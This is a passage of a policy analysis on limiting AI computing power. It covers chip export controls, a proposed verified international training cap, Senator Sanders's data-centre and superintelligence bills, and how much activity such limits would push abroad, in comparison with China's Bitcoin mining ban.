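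If a government attached conditions to new chips, such as the location checks in the Chip Security Act, those conditions would cover 60% of the world's computing power after a year. If it instead stopped all sales, the world would have 60% less computing power after a year than it otherwise would have had, but no less than on the day sales stopped. A developer that already owned 100,000 H100s could still train a large model on them, and could do a little more with them each year as methods improved.

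Current American proposals are narrower than either. The U.S. Senate's bipartisan *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports* bill, or AI OVERWATCH Act, would require licences to export certain chips. In May, the Office of Sen. Banks (2026) described legislation that would make the Commerce Department certify that a buyer will not support an adversary's military or intelligence services, and would speed up exports to allies through trusted American companies. Such rules change who gets the chips but hardly affect how many there are, because other customers would buy what China could not.

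People who favour export controls intend them to keep China behind in computing power. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that computing power was likely to decide the competition with China, and that China's best chips were falling further behind, in significant part because of export controls. Anthropic also argues that democracies should keep their lead in computing power and stop making it easier for China's Communist Party to catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in this policy. Keeping the lead would not reduce the world's AI computing, but it does affect how much a country risks by slowing down on its own.

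### Agreements between governments

The most detailed plan for a verified international limit is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Under the plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the estimated computation used to train GPT-4, and monitor runs above 10²². People could still use existing models.

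The requirements for chips and sites are much stricter than any current export rule. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that monitors could check, and members would track new chips from the factory onward. The threshold of 16 makes sense given the training limits, because 16 H100s running at a third of their peak speed would need about six years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only about three weeks to reach 10²².

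Monitors would have to start by finding chips that nobody has located. Epoch AI has identified the owners of most leading AI chips, but the sites of only about 15%. Under a licensing rule, this problem shrinks as new chips make up more of the total. If a national limit succeeded in slowing production, old chips would remain a large part of the total for years, and finding them would be most of the monitors' work. Sastry and colleagues had earlier suggested a further safeguard, requiring several parties to approve a large training run before it starts. Every member would then know about each such run at a declared site, but the safeguard would not reveal runs at undeclared sites.

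The AI Futures Project estimates that, under a similar deal, a competent Chinese effort could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing. This is the closest thing to a leakage rate for an agreement. The estimate is far below 31%, but its median, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, would be enough for 15 of the runs in the first table. Members would still be much better off than under a national limit, because the hidden chips would have to be run in secret and could not earn back their cost by openly serving customers.

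Other calls for a joint limit are shorter and leave others to work out how to verify it. Senator Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), opens with several of them. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio asked for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. According to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, backs a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China, and warns against the United States delaying alone. Both executives care about who reaches the frontier first, and a fall in the world's total computing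 power does not measure that.

Governments have given mixed signs. In September, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) put catastrophic AI risk at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. The same week, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Chinese experts told Qi that Americans who want to slow down and those who don't both aim to contain China. Officials in Beijing who believe that may well see a request for chip inventories as espionage.

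### Proposals in Congress and the states

Sanders has introduced two bills that would limit AI in the United States, and they treat relocation very differently. The U.S. Senate bill on data centres, dated 25 March, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on safety, jobs and the environment, but existing sites could keep running. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or racks that draw at least 20 kilowatts. The Energy Department would report on each site every quarter and could inspect it.

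If the moratorium froze American computing power that would otherwise have doubled every nine months, the country would have 60% less after a year than without the law. With 31% leakage, the world would lose 0.603 × 0.69, or about 42% of what the United States would have had. Leakage might well be higher, since the chips that American companies could no longer install would be for sale to buyers abroad.

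Section 4 of the bill is meant to prevent this by forbidding the export of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries have such laws, so American chip designers would lose most of their customers both at home and abroad. The world's AI computing would almost stop growing, apart from what Huawei and other makers outside American control could supply. Section 4 would therefore have a far larger effect than a national limit alone, but it would also do far more harm. It would give every other government a strong reason to finance its own chip industry. It would also still let American companies rent computing power in existing data centres abroad.

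The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders introduced with Representative Greg Casar in September, limits what developers may build. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems permanently and pause advanced development until a new federal department had rules in place. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". On relocation, the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls. This promise to negotiate is weaker than the earlier bill's export ban and would do little in the first months of a pause.

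The bill's wording may limit how much AI training American companies move abroad. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. An American company that paid to train such a system in Malaysia would seem to break that rule as clearly as one that trained it in Texas. However, foreign companies could still buy the idle chips and hire the engineers.

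Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, objects mainly to how much it covers. The first trait on the bill's list is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, and the sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research. If so, the bill would outlaw products that people already use, and their users would switch to the closest foreign substitute. Casar has since talked about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI. That version would affect the internal research of a few companies and hardly any customers, so it should push less activity abroad. It would also be harder to enforce by counting chips, because the same chips are used for permitted research.

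Supporters of the September bill argue from the size of the risk. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. The sponsors do not claim that an American ban would be enough, since the plan in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* includes agreements to stop superintelligence "anywhere in the world".

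Some critics have objections unrelated to relocation. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, warns of lost medical advances and productivity. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good* makes the argument about other countries more directly, opposing a moratorium because China is not slowing down. *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings* (Bennett, 2026) reports that Senator John Fetterman said "China wins" when New York paused construction of AI data centres in July.

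The argument about China mixes two claims. The first is that computing would move from America to China, which is leakage. American law already keeps most of the relevant chips out of China, and a company that couldn't build in New York would be far more likely to build in Ohio. A pause in one state would therefore probably push nearly all the affected computing to other states, which hardly matters if the pause is meant to protect local electricity bills. The second claim is that China would do what it was going to do anyway. That isn't leakage, so it would not reduce the limit's net effect, but it would change the balance between the two countries.

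How fast the balance would change depends on the size of America's lead. If American companies controlled two thirds of the roughly 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, they had about 15 million. China had about 1.9 million inside its borders. If America froze its stock and China's doubled every nine months, China would need about 27 months to catch up. It would probably take longer, because China cannot get chips at that rate, although the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad would shorten the time. America's lead in models is smaller than its lead in chips, so Chinese developers might match American models much sooner. The critics are right that an American pause would reduce the lead, but a six-month pause to write rules would reduce it much less than a permanent one.

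The September bill has stalled in the Senate Commerce Committee, and Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats will control both chambers, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, would still have to sign it.

### Where AI and mining differ most

Several of these estimates rely on the 31% figure from mining, and there are good reasons to doubt that it applies to AI computing. Because Bitcoin pays miners a fixed total amount, miners elsewhere earned more after China's ban. If the United States had joined the ban, the two countries would have removed about 63% of the hashrate, based on their April 2021 shares, and miners elsewhere would have earned 2.7 times as much as before. Each country that joins a limit on mining therefore makes mining more profitable in the countries that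 stay out.

AI has no equivalent of the Bitcoin rule that raises the remaining miners' earnings when others stop mining. Foreign companies gain from another country's limit on AI computing mainly by buying cheaper chips or by serving customers who have lost their suppliers. A government can reduce both gains by controlling chip exports and by limiting training instead of use. A well-designed limit on training should therefore push less activity abroad than the mining ban did. A ban on running models would have effects closer to those of the mining ban, because customers would turn to foreign suppliers, who could raise their prices until they had built more capacity.

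There are also few AI companies, and they depend on staff and customers who cannot easily move. A Chinese miner could ship his machines to Kazakhstan in a container and follow them. Thousands of researchers with families and visas would be slower to move, and those who endorsed the September bill might refuse. Large listed companies have too much to lose to run secret clusters, so a national limit would probably leave much less hidden activity at home than China's ban did. But these companies already own data centres on several continents, and one decision by one of them could move more computing than all of Kazakhstan's miners did. The small number of companies therefore makes a limit easier to enforce at home, without making relocation much harder for a company that is legally free to leave.

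Governments may also want AI far more than they wanted mining. China's leaders saw mining as a financial risk and a drain on electricity, and Kazakhstan's turned against it within months. Feith describes China's government as "willing and able to mobilize resources behind strategic technologies". A government like that would build power plants for companies escaping a limit elsewhere, whereas Kazakhstan rationed electricity. Stronger demand for AI could push leakage well above mining's rate, and it gives governments more reason to cheat on an agreement. But a government that prizes AI also has a reason to keep its chips from rivals, whereas China let anyone buy its mining machines.

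Voters do not always share their government's enthusiasm for data centres. In the November 2026 midterm elections, Americans passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, and Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). If people in other democracies feel the same, a company that left one country because of a limit could spend years looking for a place that would accept its data centres.
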